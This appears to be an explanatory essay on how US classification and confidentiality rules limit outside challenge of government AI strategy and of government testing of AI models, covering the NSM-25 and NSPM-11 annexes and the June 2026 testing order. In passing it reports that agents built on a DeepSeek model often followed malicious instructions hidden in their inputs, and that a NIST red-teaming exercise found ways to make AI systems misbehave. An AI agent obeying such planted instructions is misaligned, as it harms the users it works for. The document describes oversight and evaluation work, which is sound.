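# Classified AI strategy and how outsiders can challenge it

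## How classification works and what an outside challenge needs

Classified AI strategy is the part of a government's planning for artificial intelligence (AI) that it keeps secret under formal security rules. In the United States, it includes the classified annexes (secret attachments) to the 2024 and 2026 presidential memoranda on AI, the secret benchmarks officials use to judge what AI models can do in cyberattacks, and defence plans that involve AI. Britain and other states keep comparable material secret under their own rules. These documents record what a government wants from AI, what it believes about the technology and about its rivals, and what it has decided to do.

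Outside challenge is criticism of a strategy by people who did not write it and do not answer to those who did. These critics look for assumptions that will not hold and options that nobody considered. When the strategy is classified, most of them are not allowed to read it. An economist who doubts that export controls work, or an engineer who knows that a planned safety test cannot detect what its designers hope to detect, has to guess what the government believes before arguing with it. Outside challenge therefore becomes harder as the government keeps more of its strategy secret.

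This matters more because strategies are harder to test than machines. When a bridge design fails a load test or software crashes, engineers can usually see the failure soon, fix it and test again. A strategy's results may come late, only once, or never. A government that assumes in 2026 that its rival will stay two years behind doesn't find out whether it was right until 2028, after it has spent the money. A plan to deter an attack gets a single trial, and if no attack comes, nobody can tell whether the plan worked or the rival never meant to attack. War games and pilot projects can test parts of a plan, but whoever designs a war game can write the plan's own assumptions into the rules. Until the results are known, people have to judge a strategy mostly by argument.

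### Who may classify, and what

The US government classifies information mainly under presidential orders rather than statutes. The most notable exception, Lauren Harper writes in *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), is nuclear weapons information, which falls under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The main rules are in *Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama signed in 2009, and a later president can rewrite them without Congress's approval.

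Under that order, an official may classify information only if she holds "original classification authority", the power to make the initial decision that something is secret. The government must own or control the information, or have had it produced. The information must also fall into at least one of eight categories, which include military plans, intelligence activities, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure, and scientific, technological or economic matters that relate to national security. Finally, the official must be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that unauthorised release could reasonably be expected to cause. Almost any serious government paper on AI would fit at least one of the categories, so the real limit is the official's forecast of damage.

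The classification level depends on how much damage disclosure is expected to cause: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. If officials have significant doubt about which level applies, they must choose the lower one. If they have significant doubt about whether to classify the information at all, they must leave it unclassified. The order gives nobody a right to enforce either rule in court.

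The president, the vice president, agency heads and officials they designate hold original authority to classify information. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives unit that supervises the system, counted 1,661 delegations of this authority in its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). Far more people make derivative classification decisions, because anyone who copies, extracts or summarises secret material must carry its marking into the new document. They often use a classification guide, a manual that lists which facts are secret and at what level. For fiscal 2017, the last year with figures, Harper gives 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, a ratio of more than 800 to one.

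The quality of the guides therefore matters, and the limited evidence suggests it is poor. In fiscal 2024, ISOO inspected nine guides from the State Department, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the Commerce Department, which houses the government's civilian AI testing unit. It found eight of them deficient. Some of the faults were clerical, such as a missing signature, and nine guides are not a representative sample of the whole government. But three of the nine either gave no specific reasons for classification or left the decision to whoever was using the guide, so an analyst can mark a paper secret without learning why.

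The order also forbids officials to classify information, or keep it classified, to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment to a person or agency, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that doesn't need protection. An official who breaks this rule can lose the power to classify, or her job. But the ban is difficult to apply because it depends on the official's purpose. A report of a failed AI test may both embarrass the agency that ran it and help an adversary, and the official can cite the adversary without mentioning the embarrassment. Someone who has never seen the report cannot prove which reason motivated her.

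People who have seen classified information are better placed to challenge its classification. Under the White House order, "authorized holders" of information are encouraged and expected to challenge markings they think improper. The order forbids retribution against them and lets them appeal to an interagency panel. In fiscal 2024 the panel received one such appeal, from a holder at the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service. ISOO reports that the panel upheld the NSA's decision but required it to mark the information in finer detail. The figure leaves out challenges that agencies settled internally, so it is weak evidence of how often insiders object. Even a successful challenge changes only the marking on a document and leaves the strategy in it unchanged.

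### Who may read it

To read a classified document, a person needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need-to-know. A clearance is an agency's finding that she is eligible to see secrets up to a given level. Newcomers tend to overlook need-to-know, which is a decision within the executive branch that she requires specific information to "perform or assist in a lawful and authorized governmental function". A Top Secret clearance alone doesn't entitle its holder to read any particular document. If a professor with that clearance wants to read an annex because she suspects it is wrong, she has no need-to-know unless officials decide that her criticism would help the government do its work.

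Agencies may waive need-to-know for historians, for former presidents and vice presidents, and for former senior appointees, who may see only papers that they handled in office. The order offers no such waiver to a critic of current policy. (Legislators and courts come to secrets by other routes.)

Compartments further restrict access within a classification level. The strictest form in the order is the special access program. Unless the president authorises one, only six senior officials or their principal deputies may create it. Unless a statute requires the program, they must find that the threat to the information, or its vulnerability, is exceptional and that the normal rules for its level will not protect it. The number of people with access must be "reasonably small". For the most sensitive programs, an agency head may limit ISOO's access to its director, who must then check alone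 whether the program follows the rules. Compartments can also separate a plan from its evidence, so someone cleared to read a decision may never see the intelligence report that led to it.

### Three kinds of hidden work

Much of what governments and companies hide about AI is not classified, and how an outsider can challenge it depends on what keeps it secret. To challenge classified work, a critic must get officials either to give her access or to declassify it, which they may have to do anyway after a set number of years.

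Other government work is unclassified but unpublished. Some of it is labeled "controlled unclassified information", which covers material that needs careful handling, such as private data, business secrets or police files. Agencies have been slow to apply the label uniformly, and ISOO (2026) was still signing new guidance on it in September. Anyone may request these records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and sue if the agency refuses. To win, the agency must show that one of the act's exemptions applies, and the label alone is not an exemption.

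The Pentagon wants to change that for its own records. In June 2026 it proposed a new exemption. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, it would cover information that carries the label and counts as "national security information", once the defence secretary finds in writing that the harm of disclosure outweighs the public interest. The Department of Defense argues that such records can reveal vulnerabilities in its operations and programs to adversaries, and that a uniform rule would make its decisions more consistent. Transparency advocates told CBS News (*Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*, 2026) that the change could significantly reduce public scrutiny of the largest federal agency. EPIC (2026), a privacy and civil liberties group, joined a coalition that urged four congressional committees to reject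 the proposal. The existing law does leave some sensitive but unclassified records exposed. But under the proposal, an unclassified Pentagon plan for AI could become about as hard to get as a Secret one, even though no official had found that it met the standard for classification.

Companies hold the remaining kind of hidden work and protect it with contracts. The classification order covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it, which leaves out most of what an AI developer learns about its own models. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat the Atomic Energy Act, which classified nuclear research, as a reasonable precedent for classifying private AI research by statute. But they expect the courts to see such a scheme as a prior restraint on speech, which is presumptively unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate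 and irreparable threat to public safety.

An outsider who wants to see a company's unpublished evidence usually signs a nondisclosure agreement and accepts the company's terms. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has disclosed that earlier deals required it to submit some evaluation reports to the companies for review and approval. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies had no right to approve the industry-wide publication, which METR considers a real improvement. But a company that disliked where the work was heading could have withdrawn at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, and readers would not have known that it took part. METR writes that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

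Classification and contract can also restrict the same work. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, renegotiated its agreements with those three companies so that their models could be tested in classified environments. The following month President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It calls for a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government early access to the most capable models, subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure terms. Even if a critic persuaded the government to declassify a result from such a test, the company's agreement might still keep it from her.

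### Strategy, test results and operations

A secret paper on AI may contain strategy, test results and operational detail, and the case for secrecy differs for each. Strategy consists of aims, assumptions and choices. An invented example is "We will keep a one-year lead in the most capable models, assuming export controls hold until 2030, and will accept lighter safety testing to do so." A test result might read "In nine of forty runs the model broke into a copy of a regional power company's control network without human help." Operational detail tells people how to carry out a particular act, and might read "The team will enter the rival's data centre through the cooling contractor's maintenance account on 14 March."

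The sentence about the data centre most plausibly needs secrecy. Publishing it would immediately wreck the operation, and someone questioning the policy of breaking into data centres has little need to know the date. In the power company example, the government could often release the score and withhold the method of attack, though a thief could use even the score alone to identify which model is worth stealing.

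The strategic sentence usually has the weakest claim to secrecy, and it is the one critics most need to see. A rival would learn from it how large a lead the other side thinks it needs. But most of the sentence is a view about how the world works, and it depends on judgements about export controls and the value of safety testing. People outside government may well know more about both subjects than the people who wrote it. Some strategy, such as a fallback position in a negotiation, does become useless once published.

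The classification order requires officials to mark which portions of a document are secret. Where the secret part is small, they should, whenever practicable, put it in a classified addendum and leave the rest open. But another clause lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new that itself meets the standard for secrecy. A strategy is very often a compilation of known facts, put together to support a choice.

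### The four conditions

For an outside challenge to work, the critic needs access, competence, independence and effect.

Access means seeing both the document and its evidence. A critic who reads that a rival is two years behind, but cannot see the reports behind that estimate, can check little more than whether the plan is consistent. Competence means knowing both AI and the plan's policy field. A machine-learning researcher may miss how a plan would affect an alliance, and a diplomat may accept a claim about AI models that the researcher would immediately reject.

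A critic is independent if the strategy's author did not choose her, does not pay her and cannot dismiss her. But the executive branch decides who is eligible for access to classified material and who needs to know, so the people whose work is under challenge, or their colleagues, often control whether the critic keeps her access.

An outside challenge has effect when someone must answer it. The answer can be a refusal, as long as it includes reasons and comes from a person with the power to change the plan.

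A critic can meet three of these conditions and still fail. Suppose a computer scientist has spent ten years on arms control, holds a Top Secret clearance and is paid by a university. A department that had no part in writing a classified annex arranges for her to read it and the intelligence behind it. She notices that the annex assumes export controls will hold for four years, while the intelligence describes smugglers who already supply the rival with chips. She writes a twelve-page paper on the problem. The office that wrote the annex thanks her and files the paper. No rule requires the office to respond to her criticism, and her nondisclosure agreement bars her from telling the people who could force it to respond.

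## The classified annexes to the US presidential memoranda on AI

On 24 October 2024, President Biden signed a memorandum with a classified annex. The public part is the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually known as NSM-25. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called it by far the most comprehensive statement yet of American national security strategy on AI. Officials told CSIS that early strategy papers on nuclear weapons and space had inspired the memorandum.

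Officials have disclosed very little about the annex. The memorandum's opening section describes it in one sentence, as covering "additional sensitive national security issues", including how to counter adversaries' use of AI that puts American security at risk. In June 2024 Maher Bitar, a leader of the National Security Council staff, had already told an audience that part of the memorandum would stay classified. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), the transcript of a briefing for reporters on the eve of publication, an unnamed senior official said that most of the memorandum was unclassified and that the annex "primarily addresses adversary threats". Four reporters then asked about autonomous weapons, voluntary commitments by companies, unreliable commercial models and export controls, but none asked about the annex.

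"Including" and "primarily" both leave room for other subjects, which the White House did not name.

### What the annex was attached to

Biden had ordered the memorandum a year earlier, in his October 2023 executive order on AI. According to Tech Policy Press' *White House AI Memo Promises to Balance National Security Interests*, the memorandum had to address both AI in "national security systems" (a range of defence and intelligence applications) and military and intelligence uses of AI generally. The White House built the public text around three aims.

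The first was that the United States should lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI. To that end, the departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security had to use all available legal authorities to bring in skilled people from abroad. The White House chief of staff's office had to coordinate faster permits for data centres and the power and fibre lines that serve them. The director of the National Economic Council had 180 days to coordinate an assessment of the American AI industry's advantages and the risks to them. National Security Council staff and the office of the Director of National Intelligence had 90 days to review the government's intelligence priorities and recommend how to spot foreign threats to American AI and chip companies sooner. The intelligence director's office then had to list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt the AI supply chain.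 Commerce's AI Safety Institute took charge of voluntary unclassified testing of AI models, and other agencies had to develop classified tests.

The second aim was to use powerful AI for national security, with safeguards. Defence and intelligence officials had 30 days to set up a working group on buying AI, and the group had 210 days to recommend changes to the purchasing rules. A companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, limited how agencies could use AI. It prohibited them, for example, from taking the human out of the loop in actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. "High-impact" uses, those that could seriously endanger security, rights or safety, required minimum precautions such as testing, data checks and human oversight. CSIS explains that an agency's chief AI officer could waive the precautions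 on certain grounds, including that they would unacceptably impede critical operations.

The White House published the framework on the same day as the memorandum. This partly addressed a July 2024 letter in which more than a dozen civil society groups complained that "little is known" about the AI used by the country's largest intelligence, homeland security and law enforcement agencies (AFP, *US unveils national security memorandum on AI*, 2024). But the memorandum required agencies to send their yearly inventories of high-impact AI only to their own heads and the president's national security adviser. The American Civil Liberties Union objected that the agencies were "left to police themselves" (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development*, 2024).

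The third aim was a stable international framework for governing AI. The State Department had 120 days to write a strategy for promoting international norms, with guidance on how to engage competitors as well as allies.

Departments also had to write their own rules for AI in national security systems. The White House told them to keep these rules unclassified and make them public as far as feasible and appropriate, but allowed them to add classified annexes. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many such annexes they wrote under NSM-25.

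### What a careful reader can infer

The most informative clue about the annex is a reporting requirement near the end of the public text. It directs seven agency heads to report to the president within 270 days, and every year after that for at least five years, on "their taskings in all sections of this memorandum, including this memorandum's classified annex". The seven lead the departments of State, Defense, Commerce and Energy, the intelligence director's office, the US mission to the United Nations, and the foreign aid agency USAID. Four intelligence agencies, including the CIA and the NSA, had to contribute their own reports through the intelligence director.

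This clause implies that the annex gave orders and was more than an intelligence briefing attached to a policy, because agencies had to account for the "taskings" in it. It also implies that the White House wanted to follow the work for years.

The list of seven agencies that had to report is a poor guide to who had work under the annex. USAID and the UN mission both appear in the public section on international norms, which is enough to explain why they had to report. Their presence on the list therefore doesn't show that they had secret tasks, or that USAID had a hidden role in countering a rival's AI. The list also omits the departments of Justice and Homeland Security, although both had public tasks.

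Beyond these conclusions a reader has to guess, and some guesses have more behind them than others.

- A fairly safe guess is that the annex names China. The public text never does, as CSIS notes, but one of the officials who briefed reporters named China twice, once as a rival that might surprise the United States.
- A plausible guess is that it ordered intelligence agencies to track how rivals use AI in their armed forces and spy services. The public text tells them to watch for threats to American AI companies but gives no agency the job of tracking or countering a rival's own military AI, which is roughly the subject that officials ascribed to the annex.
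- A weak guess is that some of the secret tasks fell due within 270 days, when the first reports did. Public deadlines ran from 30 to 540 days, and an agency could equally have reported on unfinished work.

One reason to doubt the second guess is that in 2026 the Trump administration publicly ordered the intelligence director to prioritise collecting and analysing information on threatening foreign AI. If a president can publish that order, Biden's officials had less reason to hide a similar one, and its absence from their public text may mean that they never gave it. Gaps in the text are also weak evidence because CSIS counts rivals among the four likely audiences of NSM-25, so officials presumably chose what to leave out with Chinese and Russian analysts in mind.

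Readers cannot work out the annex's assumptions or choices from the public text. "Countering adversary use of AI" could mean detecting forged videos, warning allies, tightening export controls, or breaking into a rival's data centre. The public text does not show whether the annex discussed sabotage or force, or what would trigger them. It also does not show how far the drafters believed China lagged behind, how quickly they expected the gap to change, what intelligence they relied on, or whether any agency disagreed.

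The public part is much easier to challenge. In it, the White House wrote that the forces behind recent AI progress showed little sign of abating. It also warned that competitors might soon spend more on research than American developers could match without supportive government policies. An economist can check that warning against investment figures and, if she thinks it is wrong, explain why. The day after the release, CNAS (2024), another Washington think tank, posted the text with its experts' comments between the lines. For the annex, those experts could comment only on the one-sentence description and the clause about reporting.

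### The replacement of 2026

Biden left office 88 days after he signed NSM-25, and all but two of its tasks with deadlines came due under President Trump. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on his first day but left the memorandum formally in force for more than sixteen months, until he replaced it on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

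The new memorandum has four headings: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Agencies must adopt the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers, and adapt commercial or open-source AI where they can. They must make sure no company can disable, degrade or materially alter a system the military relies on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, as far as the law permits. Commanders and agency heads are accountable for keeping AI use lawful and constitutional.

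Section 3(f) "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". The White House did not list the associated guidance, but it presumably includes the public framework and the rules that departments wrote under NSM-25, along with any secret annexes to those rules. Section 3(f) doesn't mention NSM-25's own annex either, but Biden's text counted the annex among the memorandum's sections, so the natural reading is that Section 3(f) rescinded it too. This is an inference, because a secret instruction could have kept some of the annex's tasks in force without outsiders knowing.

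The rescission also ended the reporting that Biden had ordered, which was to be annual for at least five years. The first reports on the annex were due on 21 July 2025, and the memorandum was rescinded before the second round came due a year later. No rule required anyone to publish the first round. NSPM-11's public text does not require similar reports to the president on work done under its own annex.

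Section 3(d) of Trump's memorandum orders the new annex in a single sentence, with a deadline of 3 September 2026, 90 days after signing. It describes the contents only as "sensitive national security issues" and, unlike Biden's text, doesn't mention adversaries. Unlike most of the tasks around it, this one has no named official who must do the work. Biden's annex came with his public memorandum, but Trump's had not yet been issued when he signed. If the old annex lapsed on 5 June, the government may have had no presidential annex on AI for up to three months, unless an unpublished order covered the gap.

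By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, there appeared to be no public confirmation that the annex existed. This is weak evidence either way. Nobody has to announce a classified annex, so the White House could have issued it on time, issued it late or abandoned it.

### What the public is supposed to see

NSPM-11 also ordered much other work. The table lists the main products, their deadlines, and the memorandum's provisions on publishing them.

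| Product | Due | Rule on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Joint strategy for AI risk management, with baseline security practices | 3 October 2026 | Officials review it "prior to publication" |
| Standard methods for testing and verifying national security AI | 3 October 2026 | Officials review them "prior to publication, where appropriate" |
| Policy for governing AI in national security systems | 3 September 2026 | None |
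| Updated directive on autonomous weapons | 3 September 2026 | None |
| Roadmap for access to advanced computing | 3 September 2026 | None |
| Updated procurement processes | 3 October 2026 | None |
| AI curriculum for national security staff | 3 October 2026 | None |
| Strategy for working with allies on foreign AI threats | No date | None |
| Waivers for companies that would otherwise lose contracts | Written report within 30 days of each waiver | None; reports go to two presidential advisers |
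| Classified annex | 3 September 2026 | Secret |

Only the risk management strategy is unconditionally expected to be published, and the memorandum sets a date for submitting it but not for releasing it. The testing methods may exist at several classification levels, so the public could get all of them, a shortened version or nothing. Agencies may choose whether to publish most of the other products. The directive on autonomous weapons, for instance, was already public.

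For a critic, the governance policy is probably the most important entry. It is the most likely successor to Biden's framework, since it has to set the rules for how agencies may use AI in national security systems. Under NSM-25, such rules were public by default, and an agency that wanted secrecy had to put the sensitive part in an annex. NSPM-11 drops that default. It still says the policy should match the government's civilian AI rules as closely as appropriate, so a reader can use those as a rough guide. But a critic would most want to examine the security agencies' exceptions, and the civilian rules don't show where those are.

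Other parts of the new policy were also slow to appear. Three days before NSPM-11, Trump ordered terms under which developers would give the government early access to their models. Those terms were still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

### Reasons and assessments

In its *Fact Sheet* on the new memorandum, the White House justified the change by calling NSM-25 outdated and saying that it had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and fostered a dangerous dependence on single suppliers. NSPM-11 itself also criticizes "undue bureaucracy".

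Outsiders can check these reasons against the public text of NSM-25, which supports some better than others. NSM-25 did impose a good deal of procedure, including governance boards, inventories, annual reports, and minimum precautions for high-impact uses. Biden's officials had argued that clear rules would speed adoption, because staff who don't know what is allowed tend to avoid experimenting. Which side was right depends on how agencies behaved, and the fact sheet offers no evidence on that. The text gives less support to the charge about suppliers. NSM-25 directed its working group on procurement to make it easier for inexperienced companies to compete, so that the government would have a wide range of AI systems to choose from. Agencies may have become dependent on one supplier anyway, but that would have gone against the published policy. The fact sheet doesn't specify which mandates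 were ideological.

None of these reasons refers to the annex. The administration has not said publicly whether it thought Biden's secret plans against rivals were too timid, too aggressive, or based on a bad estimate.

Nguyen and Horowitz assessed the change in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, found more continuity than change. Both presidents wanted humans in the chain of command to remain accountable for military AI, and his main doubt was whether anyone would trust this White House to carry the policy out. Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, saw a larger shift. He wrote that Biden had sent the testing of advanced models to a civilian standards body, while Trump brought it inside the security agencies and wrote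 it into contracts. This somewhat overstates the contrast, because NSM-25 had already left each agency to evaluate the AI it meant to use for national security. Nguyen is more convincing when he points out that NSPM-11 bans unlawful surveillance but doesn't settle who decides what is unlawful. He wants Congress to write the limits into law.

The privacy group EPIC was much more critical. It wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the old framework had named prohibited uses and required precautions for risky ones, and that NSPM-11 had nothing comparable. It also objected that the new memorandum refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although constitutional protections also cover noncitizens in the United States. EPIC was right about the memorandum itself, but whether the protections are gone depends on the governance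 policy that was due in September, which the White House does not have to publish.

Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* for the Arms Control Association, read the same memorandum almost the opposite way. He took its demands for testing and its ban on unlawful surveillance as signs of a more careful administration. Much of the disagreement arises because Klare compared NSPM-11 with Trump's own 2025 orders, which had told officials to end Biden's regulation of advanced AI, while EPIC compared it with NSM-25. Both comparisons are fair, and readers can judge between them because the documents are public.

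Nobody outside government can compare the annexes in that way. *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), from Fudan University in China, says that the secrecy of the operational details makes it hard for outside observers to evaluate how the United States would change its rules on autonomous weapons, human oversight and command responsibility.

Suppose, hypothetically, that Biden's annex told agencies to plan for a rival two years behind, and Trump's cut that to six months. This would be a major change in American strategy, because a government that expects to lose its lead within months has far more reason to rush models into service or sabotage a competitor. The new figure might come from excellent intelligence or from one adviser's hunch. The public record could look just as it does now in either case, or if Trump's officials had copied Biden's annex word for word.

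## Government tests of AI models whose results or rules are secret

Governments test particular AI models, and the results can affect whether a company releases one. The developer gives officials access to the model, often before the public has it. The testers set it tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or answering questions that a weapons designer might ask. They report the results to the developer, other agencies or the public, and someone decides whether to act on them. Officials can keep any of these steps secret. Since 2024 the US government has moved leadership of the testing from a civilian institute that published some of its findings to a group of security and finance officials who use a classified benchmark.

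### Open and classified testing in 2024

NSM-25 made the AI Safety Institute, in the Commerce Department, the main point of contact for AI companies. The institute had 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two advanced models before their release. The tests were to cover, among other things, whether the models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. The NSA had to develop classified tests of models' usefulness in cyberattacks. The Energy Department, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, had to develop classified and unclassified tests of nuclear and radiological risks. If an agency found that a model could do significant harm to public safety, the institute would tell the developer and recommend ways to reduce the risk, but the memorandum gave it no power to stop a release.

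One practical reason to split the work was that anyone testing whether a model can explain how to build a nuclear weapon has to know the right answer, which is secret by law. For cyber testing, many good hacking exercises are public, but the NSA knows of software flaws and attack methods that it would not give to a civilian institute.

The nuclear tests of Anthropic's models show how little of such work may reach the public. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency began testing the company's Claude models in a top-secret setting in 2024. Anthropic disclosed that the tests were taking place, but the public did not learn how well Claude did. In August 2025 the company reported that a filter it had developed with the agency told harmful nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. Readers cannot tell from this figure what Claude would have revealed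 without the filter, but it shows that a company and a nuclear agency can publish an error rate while keeping the sensitive knowledge behind it secret.

Officials can also withhold the results of a test that involves no classified material. In October 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the safety institute, held a two-day red-teaming exercise in Virginia. A few dozen researchers tried to make several AI systems misbehave. In August 2025 Wired reported that they had found 139 new ways to do so, and that some of the risk categories in NIST's own guidance were too vague to use. NIST never released the report on the exercise, so the companies and researchers who used the guidance did not get to see the evidence that it needed work. People familiar with the matter told Wired that officials had feared a clash with the incoming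 Trump administration.

### What the institutes publish

In its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, signed in 2024, NIST secured access to major new models before and after their release. The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. NIST still published some results in late 2024, in joint reports with its British counterpart on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. The reports compared each model with earlier ones. Both came out a few weeks after the models were released, so readers could use them to criticise the tests but not to object to the releases in advance.

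Under President Trump the institute became CAISI, and in September 2025 it published a detailed evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI found that software agents built on one of them were on average twelve times more likely than American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they worked on. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI could test them without the company's cooperation and publish the results without its consent. Publishing is harder when an American developer lends CAISI an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement. Outsiders may therefore learn more from CAISI about a Chinese model than about an American one.

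CAISI extended its access in May 2026 through agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the administration's AI policy, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that the three new agreements cover tests before and after release, and that developers may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers need these versions because a model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one, and a thief or a clever user might get past the refusal. Staff from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security take part through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs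 Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. Many officials can therefore see the results even if they are not made public.

Five weeks after CAISI signed those agreements, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented Trump's new executive order. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The Journal's sources expected CAISI to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, which neither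 confirmed nor denied the pause.

If the pause was meant to last only while officials set up the new system, the case for it weakened in August, when they said the voluntary framework was finished. But the order also tells them to "develop and maintain" a classified benchmark, and they could use that open-ended task to justify a much longer pause. NIST announced a new platform for grading AI models in July, as Kelley reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). This shows that the agency could still speak publicly about testing in general, but it is poor evidence that CAISI had resumed publishing its findings on individual models.

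Britain has kept more of its testing in one civilian body, UK AISI, which also depends on companies' voluntary cooperation and has no power to block a release. In early 2024 the institute said it would keep the details of its methods confidential because developers might otherwise manipulate the tests. It said it would publish selected results, leaving out proprietary information and anything that bore on national security. Its first results, released that May, did not name the five models tested or the companies that made them. Several of the models could solve hacking exercises written for secondary school students but struggled with university-level ones. Later reports, including the joint ones with the Americans, named the model tested.

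The risk of manipulation is a good reason to withhold test questions, because a developer who has seen them can train a model to do well or badly on them. It doesn't explain why UK AISI withheld the companies' names. A more likely reason is that the companies gave access voluntarily and might have stopped if the institute embarrassed them. This arrangement may well have given UK AISI access to more models than a stricter policy would have, but it meant that an outside critic couldn't ask a particular company what it planned to do about its score.

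### The June 2026 order, step by step

The White House had prepared a stricter version of the order in May but dropped it after companies complained of overregulation, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days' access to new models. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

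In section 3 of the signed text, Executive Order 14409, the White House lays out the following process.

1. The Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cyber agency, CISA) develop a classified way to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
2. They determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes this determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
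3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building counts as covered.
4. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the date on which it plans to release it to "other trusted partners".
5. The government and the developer choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

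Under NSM-25, the Commerce Department's institute was the companies' main contact. Commerce is now one of several offices that the three lead departments must consult. BGR notes that the drafters added the commerce secretary to that list only after May.

The order calls the benchmarking process classified but doesn't say outright that the threshold is. Axios takes the threshold to be classified too, which is the natural reading, since officials have to share the assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Under that wording, officials could show results to university scientists or to only the company concerned.

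The second step is also unclear about what the NSA director decides. The words "such a determination" directly follow the clause about the threshold, so they may mean that the director sets the threshold. They could also mean that the director rules on each model, or does both. If the director only sets the threshold, a company that disagrees with the result can argue that the testers scored its model wrongly. If the director also judges individual models, the company may have nobody else in the process to complain to. The order provides no appeal, sets no deadline for an answer and creates no right enforceable in court.

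The order counts the government's 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners. Many news reports say the 30 days are counted from the public release, which may come much later. Suppose a company plans to give a model to a few banks and power companies on 1 September and to everyone else on 15 October. The government's period would start on 2 August at the earliest. If its testers got the model that day and kept their access, they would have had it for well over two months by the time ordinary users got it.

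The order also does not specify what happens after a bad result. Under section 3, the only consequences of a model being covered are government access and a joint choice of partners. Officials get no power to require a repair or a delay, and subsection (c) says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence. In July, the Congressional Research Service also noted that developers may decline to take part, officials may define covered models too narrowly, and the review may be too short to find the risks. It warned that gathering sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems could attract attackers. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but worryingly capable in biology.

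### Restrictions before the rules were ready

Officials had until 1 August to finish the benchmark, the threshold and the framework, but the government restricted models from two companies in June.

Anthropic announced in April that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at hacking. It gave Mythos to a limited group of companies and organisations so they could look for security flaws, and in the second week of June it released a public version with more safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and a related model, Fable, and forced both out of public use, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. American rules can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. An AI company cannot easily check every user's nationality,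 which is presumably why the export controls also cut off Americans. The models returned on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions*, Conner's October article for Lawfare.

OpenAI had planned to release its new model, GPT-5.6, to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead began that day with a preview for a small group of partners, and it told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with officials to reach a general release as fast as it could. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved the general release.

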